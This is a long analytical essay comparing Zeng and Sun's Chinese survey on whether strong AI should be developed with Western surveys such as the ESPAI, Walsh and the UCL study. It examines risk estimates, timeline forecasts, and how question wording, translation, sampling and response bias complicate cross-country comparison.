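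The Chinese evidence on control is mixed. Zeng and Sun's respondents wrote about uncontrollability more than any other risk. Yet of the 1,032 respondents, 796 said that strong AI should be developed, 706 that it poses an existential risk and 707 that it can coexist harmoniously with humans, so at least 145 must have said all three. The real number is probably much higher. These respondents may have trusted people to manage the danger, or hoped that strong AI would be friendly without being managed.

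### If it is coming anyway, or is a long way off

A researcher who thinks AGI is inevitable can fear it and still want to help build it, rather than leave the work to less careful people. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among the main findings of the University College London survey, though only 51% of respondents called AGI inevitable.

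As we would expect if this explanation were right, researchers who called AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. But O'Donovan and colleagues do not report whether the researchers with that worry also wanted fast development. Since about 95% of those who called AGI inevitable named some other worry, nearly all the support for fast development could have come from people who were not especially afraid of extinction.

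Inevitability has even less support as an explanation in China. More than 76% of the people working in AI thought that strong AI could be achieved, but that doesn't mean they thought it was inevitable. The reasons for development that Zeng and Sun report don't include the argument that another country or company would build it anyway. This may be because the questionnaire asked about benefits and risks, which might not have prompted people to mention rivals.

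Researchers may also find it easier to hold both views if they think strong AI is far off. A danger a century away leaves time to solve the problem, and it may feel less real. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Those who agreed were more likely to think people overstate the catastrophic risks (a correlation of 0.33), but hardly more likely to want AGI soon. Even so, distance might explain some of the "yes" answers in China, where a respondent could support developing strong AI on the assumption that it would take generations.

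### Is a risk of extinction reason enough not to build?

All of these explanations assume that the risk of extinction can be outweighed or reduced. Some people reject that assumption because extinction would be irreversible, would kill billions of people who never agreed to take the chance, and would leave nobody to benefit from strong AI's achievements. On this view, a researcher who puts the risk at 5% has given a sufficient reason not to build strong AI. People can hold this view without accepting a forecast as extreme as that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe.

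The expected-value formula gives a similar answer if extinction is bad enough. If it is 1,000 times as bad as success is good, building strong AI is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 0.1%. The median ESPAI estimate is 50 times that. Anyone who accepts that estimate and still wants strong AI has to explain why extinction isn't that much worse, or what important factor the comparison leaves out.

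One possible reason is that strong AI might prevent extinction from other causes. The honoured Chinese experts wanted help with natural disasters, and a system that could prevent pandemics or nuclear wars might save humanity. But strong AI would lower the overall risk of extinction only if it removed more risk than it added. If it adds 5 percentage points, the other dangers must pose a total risk of more than 5%, and strong AI must remove more than 5 points of that. The surveys included no question on whether researchers believe strong AI would lower the overall risk.

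Another reply is that if strong AI is not built, people will die of diseases it might have cured. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, since only those who died in the meantime would miss the benefits. On the hypothetical Lin's numbers, building strong AI in ten years instead of forty would bring thirty extra years of benefits but add 19 percentage points of catastrophic risk.

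Few of the Chinese respondents can have treated the risk as a reason never to build strong AI. Of the 706 who saw an existential risk, at least 470, or about two-thirds, must have said yes to development, because only 236 of all the Chinese respondents did not.

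## Do Chinese researchers expect strong AI sooner or later than Western researchers?

People may approve of strong AI more readily if they think it is far off. If Chinese researchers expected it much later than Western researchers, that could partly explain the 77% support Zeng and Sun found, and their support would mean less than the same answer from Western researchers. But Field found almost no link between believing AGI is far off and wanting it soon.

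The evidence conflicts. Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese respondents expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere. But surveys that asked researchers from many countries the same questions have found that those educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner.

### What the Chinese respondents expected

More than 76% of the people working in AI told Zeng and Sun that strong AI can be achieved, and respondents in the other professions gave similar answers. Among the experts with academic honours, the share was 80.65% (50 of 62). Some doubters in that group argued that current scientific methods cannot uncover how human intelligence forms. Others said that computers still rest on mathematical logic and cannot capture how much of human society depends on chance.

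Zeng and Sun also asked respondents when they expected strong AI. Most did not expect it within ten years. The most common choice was 2050, and the second most common was "after 2120". By their count, 89.08% of all respondents and 87.88% of those working in AI chose some date, including "after 2120". The rest presumably said that strong AI would never arrive or left the question blank.

Zeng and Sun report that "never" was a more common answer in AI and the natural sciences than in the humanities and other professions. For people working in AI, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. About 12% of them named no date, compared with about 10% of everyone else.

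The answers on feasibility and timing are somewhat inconsistent. If about 76% of the people working in AI thought strong AI was achievable but almost 88% chose a date for it, roughly 30 of them gave a date without having said it was possible. Some may have chosen "after 2120" as a polite way of saying no, in which case the option's popularity would partly reflect disbelief in strong AI rather than a forecast.

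Zeng and Sun also report how far the honoured experts thought, in 2021, that autonomous AI could get by 2030. Only three of the 62 chose the human level, which would be AGI by Zeng and Sun's definitions. Thirteen chose the level of a fruit fly, ten a rat, five a marmoset, five a zebrafish and five the roundworm *C. elegans*. Seventeen expected no autonomous AI before 2030, and four thought it impossible.

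### Why the comparison with Walsh fails

Zeng and Sun's claim that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later relies on a survey by Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. They estimated when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Walsh defined HLMI as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

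The median year given for a 90% chance was 2109 among the AI experts and 2118 among the robotics experts. Zeng and Sun summarise this as "90% of AI scholars believe this time is around 2109". They compare it with their own total, which reaches about 90% only when "after 2120" is included, and infer a delay in China.

The two percentages measure different things. Walsh's 90% is how sure each expert had to be, while Zeng and Sun's is the share of people who chose a date. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI arriving by year *t*, the two calculations are:

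Walsh: the median, over all respondents, of the year *t* at which *F*ᵢ(*t*) = 0.9

Zeng and Sun: respondents who chose any date ÷ all respondents

Two imaginary groups of ten researchers show how much this matters. Everyone in the first group gives strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2109. If asked for a single date, they all say 2060. In the second group, six researchers expect strong AI in 2040 and are 90% sure it will arrive by 2045. The other four expect it in 2150 and are 90% sure it will arrive by 2160.

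| Group | Median year for a 90% chance | Option at which the running total of people reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, but each is unsure | 2109 | 2060 |
| Split, but each is confident | 2045 | "After 2120" |

The first group expects strong AI 64 years later than the second by Walsh's measure, but at least 60 years sooner by Zeng and Sun's. Walsh's measure gives later dates when individuals are unsure, while Zeng and Sun's does so when people disagree with one another. The results of "after 2120" in China and 2109 elsewhere therefore don't show which researchers expect strong AI later.

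Another problem is that Zeng and Sun's last option has no upper limit, so a total that includes it counts everyone who named any date. That total, 89.08%, would have been the same if all of them had chosen 2030.

Walsh's dates are also less exact than they look, because Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the survey's options, which were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". The medians of 2109 and 2118 are later than the last dated option, so they depend on the year Walsh used for "after 2100". The data show only that fewer than half of the experts in each group were 90% sure of HLMI by 2100.

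A fairer comparison would use the typical Chinese answer and the year by which Walsh's experts saw an even chance, which was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. The most common Chinese answer, 2050, is earlier than both, but the most common answer can be far from the median. Zeng and Sun give the share for each date only in a chart, but they write that more respondents thought strong AI could not be achieved before 2050 than thought it could. The Chinese median was therefore probably 2050 or later, and could be earlier or later than Walsh's dates.

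If the forecasts for strong AI really were later, the different definitions could also explain why. Strong AI had to match people at every task, while Walsh's HLMI had to handle only most professions, so the same person could reasonably give a later date for strong AI.

Whether Chinese researchers appear to expect strong AI sooner or later also depends on which Western survey they are compared with. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about the same kind of machine as Walsh. Their median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. These dates are 21 and 34 years earlier than those given by Walsh's AI experts. Walsh had expected such a difference because many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from a conference on AGI.

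### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Zeng and Sun also compare their result on feasibility with a poll by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. In March 2016, Etzioni asked 193 AAAI fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

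Zeng and Sun say that 75% of the fellows thought superintelligence could be realised, which they consider close to their own figure of 76%. They count everyone who did not choose "never" (6 + 54 = 60 of 80). This is reasonable, although a fellow who thought superintelligence possible but expected humanity to refuse to build it would also have chosen "never".

However, the 76% comes from a yes-or-no question about feasibility. The Chinese result comparable to Etzioni's 75% is the share who chose any date, which was 87.88% among respondents working in AI. By that measure, the Chinese respondents were more confident than the fellows. The 95% interval for the share of fellows who said "never" is about 17% to 35%, above the 12% of Chinese AI respondents who named no date. But Etzioni asked only about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI, and many people would count AGI alone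 as strong AI.

The poll provides very little information about timing, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and one who expected it in 2500 would both have chosen "more than 25 years".

Etzioni used the results to argue against alarm in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". So at least one of the fellows who gave a distant date was seriously worried, and the same could be true of Chinese respondents who chose "after 2120".

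### One questionnaire for researchers from everywhere

The ESPAI avoids most of these problems because it gives everyone the same definition of HLMI and its organisers calculate every region's result the same way. For the 2016 wave, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences and received 352 responses, which they reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

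Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046), compared with 74 years (by 2090) for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was slightly larger between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents.

These groups were small. Only 259 people answered the HLMI question. If the regions were represented in the same proportions as in the whole survey, about 79 of them had studied in Asia and 66 in North America. The number from China alone must have been smaller.

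Even so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's expected wait, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question. The coefficient for North America, relative to Asia, was 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21. North Americans therefore expected to wait about 2.9 times (*e*^1.05) as long as otherwise similar people educated in Asia, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 4.3. Europeans expected to wait about 1.7 times as long. Because the regression controlled for seniority, the gap can't be due only to Asian respondents being younger.

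The pattern was weaker for particular jobs. The table shows each group's estimate of how many years from 2016 it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could take over each job.

| Work to be automated | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
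| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |

People educated in Asia gave the earliest date for everything except AI research, for which Europeans gave a date 29 years earlier. For truck drivers, the dates from Asia and North America differed by less than half a year. Fewer than 100 people answered the question about all occupations, so the regional differences for that question are very uncertain.

The table also shows that the wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the respondents' region does. The Asian group put HLMI 30 years away but full automation of all occupations 104 years away, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

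### Did the gap last?

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference in a survey run mostly in autumn 2019. They contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and used forecasts from 289 of them. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The overall forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060.

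Zhang and colleagues report that people educated in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people educated in North America. They seem to have read a regression coefficient as a percentage. The regression modeled the logarithm of the predicted wait, and the coefficient for Asia was −0.472 with only demographic variables in the model. Since *e*^−0.472 is about 0.62, the wait was about 38% shorter, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 60%.

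Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing this result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests many variables will probably find one that looks significant by chance, so Holm's correction sets a stricter standard. The 2019 result is therefore weak evidence on its own. It deserves more weight as a repeat of the 2016 finding, because the second team had a specific result to check and found a gap in the same direction.

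Grace and colleagues report that the gap also appeared in the 2022 and 2023 waves of the ESPAI, with people who had undergraduate degrees from Asia again expecting HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. For 2023, they report that the Asian group expected it 11 years sooner than respondents from all other regions combined. That wave had far more answers, including 624 from people educated in Asia and 414 from people educated in North America.

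Much of the apparent drop in the gap, from 44 years to 11, comes from how it was calculated. The 44-year gap was between Asia and North America alone, while the 11-year gap was between Asia and everyone else, including Europeans, whose answers in 2016 were closer to the Asian ones. All the waits were also shorter by 2023, when the whole sample gave HLMI an even chance within 24 years. An 11-year gap would fit waits of roughly 17 years for the Asian group and 28 for the rest, which would make the Asian wait about 39% shorter. A similar estimate from the 2016 regression, with each region weighted by its share of respondents, gives about 47%. These estimates are rough because averaging the groups' medians doesn't generally give the median of the whole sample, but they suggest that the gap changed much less as a proportion of the wait than it did in years.

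Differences in who replied probably don't explain the pattern either. In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, a fairly small shortfall. In 2016, people educated in Asia made up 31% of respondents and 34% of a sample of those who did not respond. These comparisons can't rule out that AI enthusiasts were more likely to reply in one region than in another.

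### Can both findings be right?

The international surveys are better evidence on dates than Zeng and Sun's comparison with Walsh, but they do not describe researchers in China. "Asia" includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries, and only the 2016 results give a separate figure for China. The surveys also group respondents by where they did their undergraduate degree, and many of those educated in Asia were working or studying elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues warn that inferring where someone comes from based on their first degree can be wrong in up to 20% of cases. In addition, all the respondents had published at leading international conferences, whereas seven in ten of Zeng and Sun's respondents worked outside AI.

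Researchers in China who publish internationally might expect strong AI soon while other people there expect it much later. In Walsh's survey, however, the non-experts' median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2039, 22 years earlier than the AI experts' median. If the same were true in China, the many outsiders in Zeng and Sun's sample would have made the predicted dates earlier.

The two sets of results may not conflict. The most common Chinese answer, 2050, was 29 years away in 2021, and the Chinese-educated researchers in the 2016 ESPAI had given HLMI an even chance within 28 years. Zeng and Sun's belief that China was behind comes almost entirely from the comparison with Walsh, and their respondents' answers don't establish it.

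That makes the belief that strong AI is far off a less convincing explanation for Chinese support. If anything, the better evidence suggests that researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others. In the 2023 ESPAI, they also gave a higher median probability of an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10% among those educated in North America. But when asked specifically about human extinction or a similar loss of control over humanity's future, they gave a median probability of 10%, twice the North American and European medians.

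Zeng and Sun asked the same people when they expected strong AI and whether it should be developed. They could therefore check whether respondents who chose "after 2120" were more likely to approve of development than those who chose 2050, but they don't report that comparison.

### How quickly the dates went out of date

These forecasts reflect what researchers believed when they answered. In the 2016 ESPAI, the overall forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later. That 13-year change was larger than the gap between Asia and the other regions in the 2023 survey.

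The publication venues added in 2023 don't explain the shift, since researchers from them gave almost the same date for HLMI as the others. ChatGPT was released between the two waves, and it may have influenced the predictions of Zeng and Sun's respondents too.

Predictions about Atari games show how badly researchers could underestimate the pace of AI progress. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games by late 2033. In March 2020, DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark on those games. Even the 2019 respondents, surveyed five or six months earlier, had put the even chance at 2024.

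Researchers' forecasts were not always too late, though. By January 2022, AI had reached two of the milestones in the 2016 survey, whereas the forecasts implied about four. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

AI has advanced greatly since the 2023 wave, so the dates from these surveys are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say today. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. In the eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked about AGI timelines and returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. A similar panel in China, also asked whether strong AI should be built, could show whether support falls as the expected date gets closer.

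## Why are Chinese and Western results hard to compare?

In Zeng and Sun's survey, 77% of respondents said that strong AI should be developed. In the University College London survey, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The two teams asked different people about different things in different years, so these percentages alone don't show that Chinese researchers are far keener on the technology. Several of these differences could each change a percentage by ten points or more.

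### Wording and answer options

Field's question about when to build AGI shows how much the answer options matter, because its four options can be grouped to answer several different yes-or-no questions. The table does this with the 86 answers that Field's percentages imply.

| Yes-or-no question | Share who would say yes | 95% interval | Difference from the Chinese 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people build AGI at some time? | 93% (80 of 86) | 86–97% | 16 points higher |
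| Should people build AGI soon or faster? | 51% (44 of 86) | 41–61% | 26 points lower |
| Should people build AGI as fast as possible? | 23% (20 of 86) | 16–33% | 54 points lower |

The opinions are the same in every row, but a journalist could use the top row to report that Western researchers are more enthusiastic than Chinese ones, or the bottom row to report that they are much less enthusiastic.

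Zeng and Sun's question did not mention a date, so its wording is closest to the top row, but a respondent who took it to be about the present was answering something closer to the middle row. If 22 of the 36 people who told Field "eventually, but not soon" had said yes to Zeng and Sun's question, Field's result would also have been 77%. That is plausible, so the two surveys may not reflect any difference of opinion.

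Offering a middle option can also have a large effect on results. According to Tech Brew's figures, about three in ten of the University College London respondents took neither side on whether to develop AI as quickly as possible. If the survey had not offered that option, and those people had split in the same proportions as the rest, about 42% would have agreed instead of 29%.

Zeng and Sun's yes-or-no format also had no explicit option for respondents who were unsure. According to ChinAI, 20% of Chinese respondents to the 2019 World Risk Poll answered "don't know" when asked about AI. If a fifth of Zeng and Sun's respondents had answered "don't know", drawn in equal proportion from those who said yes and those who did not, the share saying yes would have fallen from 77% to 62%. If all of them had come from those who said yes, it would have fallen to 57%. People who choose to fill in a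 questionnaire on strong AI are probably more opinionated than the general public, so the real effect should be smaller, but the lack of a "don't know" option can only have raised the Chinese figure.

### Definitions and translation

Zeng and Sun's definition of "strong AI" included superintelligence. This was the most ambitious kind of AI that any of these surveys asked about, and probably the most frightening, so Chinese respondents should have been less willing to say yes than if the question had been milder. The lack of a "don't know" option should have made them more likely to say yes.

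Nobody has measured how much a definition changes answers about what people ought to build, but Grace and colleagues tested how wording changes forecasts in the 2023 ESPAI. They randomly divided the participants into two groups. They gave one group fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become that likely. They gave the other group fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI at 17 years, and the second group's at 34. Because the groups were random, the wording must explain nearly all of that 17-year difference. People with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI only 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a difference in wording between two surveys could easily have hidden or reversed that regional gap.

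Translation also makes the results hard to compare. The Chinese term for strong AI, 强人工智能, can suggest a conscious machine, which some people would be more reluctant to build. "Develop" can be translated as 发展 (*fāzhǎn*), as in developing a country's economy, or 开发 (*kāifā*), which is closer to developing a product. If the Chinese questionnaire used 发展, a respondent could say yes to supporting a field of research without wanting anyone to finish the machine. The noun would then lower the Chinese figure and the verb would raise it, but the English report doesn't show which effect was larger.

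### Who was asked

The Western surveys went mainly to authors of AI papers, whereas most of Zeng and Sun's respondents worked outside AI.

Zeng and Sun's text shows only that between 64% and 100% of respondents working in AI answered yes. That is a wide range for the figure most needed to compare them with Western researchers.

Zeng and Sun's general remark about the optimism of people in AI suggests that this group was more favourable than the other respondents. If so, including the others lowered the average. For example, 85% support among people in AI and 74% among everyone else would produce the published 77%. In that case, counting only people in AI would raise the Chinese figure by eight points and widen any apparent gap with the West.

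Even that comparison would be imperfect, because NeurIPS authors have had a paper accepted by reviewers at a leading conference, while respondents to the Chinese survey counted as "AI scholars" if they chose that description for themselves.

### Language, and what counts as Chinese

Roughly 300 people working in China answered the University College London survey, 8% of those who named a country. The team found them through papers in English and surveyed them in English, so they presumably read English comfortably and follow international research. The survey excluded engineers who read mostly Chinese and never publish.

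Surveying researchers who read English papers could skew the answers in either direction. These researchers may have seen more arguments that AI could cause human extinction, which could make them more cautious. But they may also be more ambitious than their colleagues and more excited about AGI.

Respondents working in China made up only 8% of the sample, so their answers could not change the total much. If all of them had wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, the share among the other respondents would be about 23%, and if none had, it would be about 32%. The overall figure of 29% is therefore a good approximation of the share outside China, but we can infer almost nothing from it about respondents in China. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in the United Kingdom with the rest and found no substantial differences on the major issues, but their paper has no such comparison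 for China. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's list of the full report's main findings includes contrasts between researchers and the public, and between optimists and pessimists, but none between countries.

A national breakdown would also require deciding who counts as Chinese. A hypothetical researcher, Chen, grew up in Chengdu, took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Toronto, became a Canadian citizen, and now works for a company in California. Grace and colleagues would put Chen in their Asian group because they sort people by first degree. O'Donovan and colleagues would count Chen as working in the United States. In a study that sorted people by nationality, Chen would be Canadian. Chen could also have been one of Zeng and Sun's Chinese participants if an old classmate had forwarded the WeChat link.

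There are many people like Chen. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports another part of the autumn 2019 survey that produced the forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. About 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia, but only 9% had a doctorate from there and 12% worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had also taken a first degree there, roughly seven in ten of those with Asian first degrees must have worked elsewhere.

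The country of a researcher's first degree is some guide to their teachers and early influences, while the country where they work is a better guide to their employers, colleagues and laws. Country of work is therefore the measure needed to find out whether staff at Chinese laboratories would support a slowdown, but it is also where the international surveys have the least data. Zhang and colleagues asked only people doing research in the United States or China to rate the two countries' militaries. Of the 126 ratings, 116 came from people in the United States and ten from people in China.

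### Who would build it?

The national make-up of a sample matters most when people's answers depend on their country, as Zhang and colleagues found when they asked about trust in organisations. Respondents were asked to suppose that each organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. They then rated how much they trusted it to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

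Chinese technology companies did badly. Tencent averaged 0.69, Alibaba 0.57 and Baidu 0.50, compared with 1.50 for OpenAI, 1.43 for Microsoft and 1.35 for Google. The only Western company to score as low was Facebook, at 0.58. But respondents with first degrees from China gave very different ratings from those with first degrees from the United States:

| Country of first degree | Average trust in Chinese companies | Average trust in Western companies |
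|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| China | 1.29 | 1.56 |

Respondents who had studied in the United States and those who had studied in China both trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, but the gap was 0.70 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. The samples are small, and people with Chinese degrees gave only 54 ratings of the three Chinese companies. Even so, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a difference this large between the two gaps would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

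The three Chinese companies had an average trust score of about 0.58 across the whole sample, and more than twice that among people with Chinese degrees. In a sample split equally between people with American and Chinese degrees, the average would have been about 0.88. The finding that AI researchers distrust Chinese technology companies therefore partly reflects where the researchers in the sample studied.

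None of the surveys specified who would build strong AI when they asked whether it should be built. A respondent in Beijing might have pictured Baidu or a state-funded institute, and one in Boston might have pictured OpenAI. If people approve more readily of a builder they trust, many American researchers who want AGI built would be less willing to see a Chinese company build it. Both countries' figures may therefore overstate support for building strong AI regardless of who builds it. Judging by the trust ratings, the overstatement is probably larger in the American figures.

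### Who replied?

Even the better response rates among the Western surveys were low, at 17% for Zhang and colleagues and 15% for the 2023 ESPAI.

A low response rate does not make a comparison worthless. Let *r* be the response rate among supporters of strong AI divided by the rate among opponents. Then:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*r* in China ÷ *r* in the West)

The odds ratio is the odds of support in China divided by the odds in the West. If supporters were twice as likely as opponents to reply in both places, both percentages would be too high but the odds ratio would be right. It would be wrong if this bias differed between the surveys. Suppose that 70% support strong AI in both places. An open link shared among enthusiasts, where supporters were 1.5 times as likely as opponents to reply (*r* = 1.5), would find 78% support. An emailed survey that appealed more to opponents,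 with an *r* of 0.75, would find 64%. The surveys would show a 14-point gap even though support was the same in both places.

Critics of the ESPAI think it was more likely to attract researchers who worry about AI. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the results, one reader argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI may not have opened the questionnaire and would have answered differently. Dietterich, for example, read the questions and then declined to take part, according to Scientific American. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen. Mitchell objected that the organisers had left out two leading conferences on AI ethics. The magazine also notes that some of AI Impacts' funders promote effective altruism, a movement that treats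 AI as one of humanity's existential threats.

Katja Grace, who leads the series, argued in reply to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. Grace and colleagues report in their paper that they offered participants $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, so that people without strong opinions would have a reason to answer. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but linked to earlier surveys, from which recipients could have inferred more about the topic.

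The team then looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. These imbalances distort a result only if the groups hold different opinions. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%.

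The median was 9% among respondents who had thought about the question a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so having too many respondents from the first group could not have pushed the overall median above 9%.

People who reacted as Dietterich did may be among the 492 who opened the questionnaire and answered nothing. If all of them had answered the question about pace and none had wanted slower progress, the share wanting AI to slow down would have fallen only from 35% to about 30%. The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the questionnaire are a larger unknown. Grace and colleagues could compare these people's jobs and citations with those of the participants, but not their opinions. The checks make it unlikely that committed worriers dominated the sample, but they could have missed a moderate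 bias, like the *r* of 0.75 in the example.

### When were they asked?

The 2023 ESPAI and the University College London survey came two to three years after Zeng and Sun's, with the release of ChatGPT in between.

The ESPAI gives a rough idea of how fast opinion can change. In the 2022 wave, 48% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 10% chance, and about fourteen months later the share was 38%. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and the two samples came from similar populations. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

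If views on whether to build strong AI can change as quickly, the delay between the Chinese and Western surveys could create or conceal a ten-point difference. The direction of any such effect is unknown, because using ChatGPT might have made the benefits of strong AI, its dangers, or both more vivid to Zeng and Sun's respondents.

All these answers also predate the events of 2026, including American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown. Grace ran another ESPAI wave in 2024, but even that is now two years old. Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave OpenAI a trust rating of 1.50 in 2019, when it had only recently changed from a non-profit to a partly commercial company and few people outside the field had heard of it.

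### Did respondents in China say what they thought?

People may give a safe answer to a sensitive question, especially where criticising the government can be risky. The Chinese government strongly promotes AI, so the safe answer to whether strong AI should be developed is probably yes. If so, any respondents who gave the safe answer instead of their own view would have inflated the 77%.

Many respondents would have to have misstated their views to change the overall result. If true support were 70%, about a quarter of the people who opposed strong AI would have had to say yes anyway, and if it were 50%, more than half would have. That seems unlikely in an anonymous questionnaire that let people skip questions, although respondents may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

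The topic itself does not seem to be off limits. Some of Zeng and Sun's respondents wrote about strong AI enslaving humanity. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence publicly noted that some Chinese professionals had signed the 2023 pause letter, and then polled people about the letter. ChinaTalk describes a public event, hosted by the Chinese non-profit The Intellectual, where prominent scientists discussed how far away AGI is and whether developers should devote more resources to safety. The panellists had attended an international meeting on AI safety in Beijing in March 2024.

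Chinese respondents will also express disapproval of AI products in surveys. ChinAI cites a public opinion study by Kostka and colleagues in which 17% of people in China supported private companies using facial recognition, compared with 30% in the United States. But criticising a company is safer than criticising the state. A respondent might speak freely about machines escaping human control but more carefully about whether the government's AI strategy is a mistake, and the question "should strong AI be developed?" involves both subjects.

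It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether respondents shaded their answers out of caution. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents with Chinese first degrees gave the Chinese government an average trust rating of 1.30, compared with 0.14 from those with American degrees. Caution could explain some of that difference, but so could a sincere difference in trust. Only 14 people with Chinese degrees rated the Chinese government, and most of them probably lived abroad.

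Researchers can test whether people shade their answers with a list experiment. They show one random group four harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. They show a second group the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Nobody should ever build strong AI". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference suggests that about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody had to state their view on it. If only 20% agree when asked directly, some people may be hiding their opinion. The estimate is imprecise, however. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in the counts, the margin of error would be about 12 points.

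Western researchers may not answer candidly either. If the value of an engineer's shares in an AI company depends on the company reaching AGI, the engineer has a reason to keep doubts private. A list experiment should therefore include both Chinese and Western researchers.

### How to make a sound comparison

The most important improvement would be to use one sampling frame, for example everyone who published at the same set of conferences in the same year, and to record where each person works as well as where they studied. The samples would not need to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

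*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For shares of 77% and 67%, this comes to 312 people per country. At the ESPAI's response rate of 15%, the organisers would have to invite about 2,100 researchers in each country. A sample drawn from conference papers would still miss engineers who do not publish, so the organisers would also need to sample from another source, such as the staff lists of AI companies.

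Everyone should also receive the same definitions, with separate questions for AGI and superintelligence. The usual safeguard for the Chinese version is back-translation. One translator puts the English questionnaire into Chinese, a second who has not seen the original translates it back, and the team investigates any differences. If 发展 came back as "promote", for instance, the team would know to choose another verb. Researchers who read both languages could receive one version at random, which would show how much the translation changes the answers.

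Even with back-translation, people may use the same scale differently. One person may choose "somewhat support" to express strong approval, while another may choose it as a polite refusal. Researchers address this with anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of fictional people that every respondent rates. Vignette A might describe a researcher who would allow AGI only after decades of safety work, and vignette B one who would build it as soon as it passed a basic safety test. Respondents rate A's, B's and their own support for AGI from 1 to 5.

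Suppose a respondent in Shanghai gives A a 3, B a 5 and herself a 4, while one in Seattle gives A a 2, B a 4 and himself a 3. Their self-ratings differ by a point, but both place themselves between A and B, so the analysis treats their positions as the same. The method assumes that people rate themselves by the same standard they apply to the fictional researchers, and that respondents in both countries understand the vignettes the same way. A team would have to test both assumptions in interviews first.

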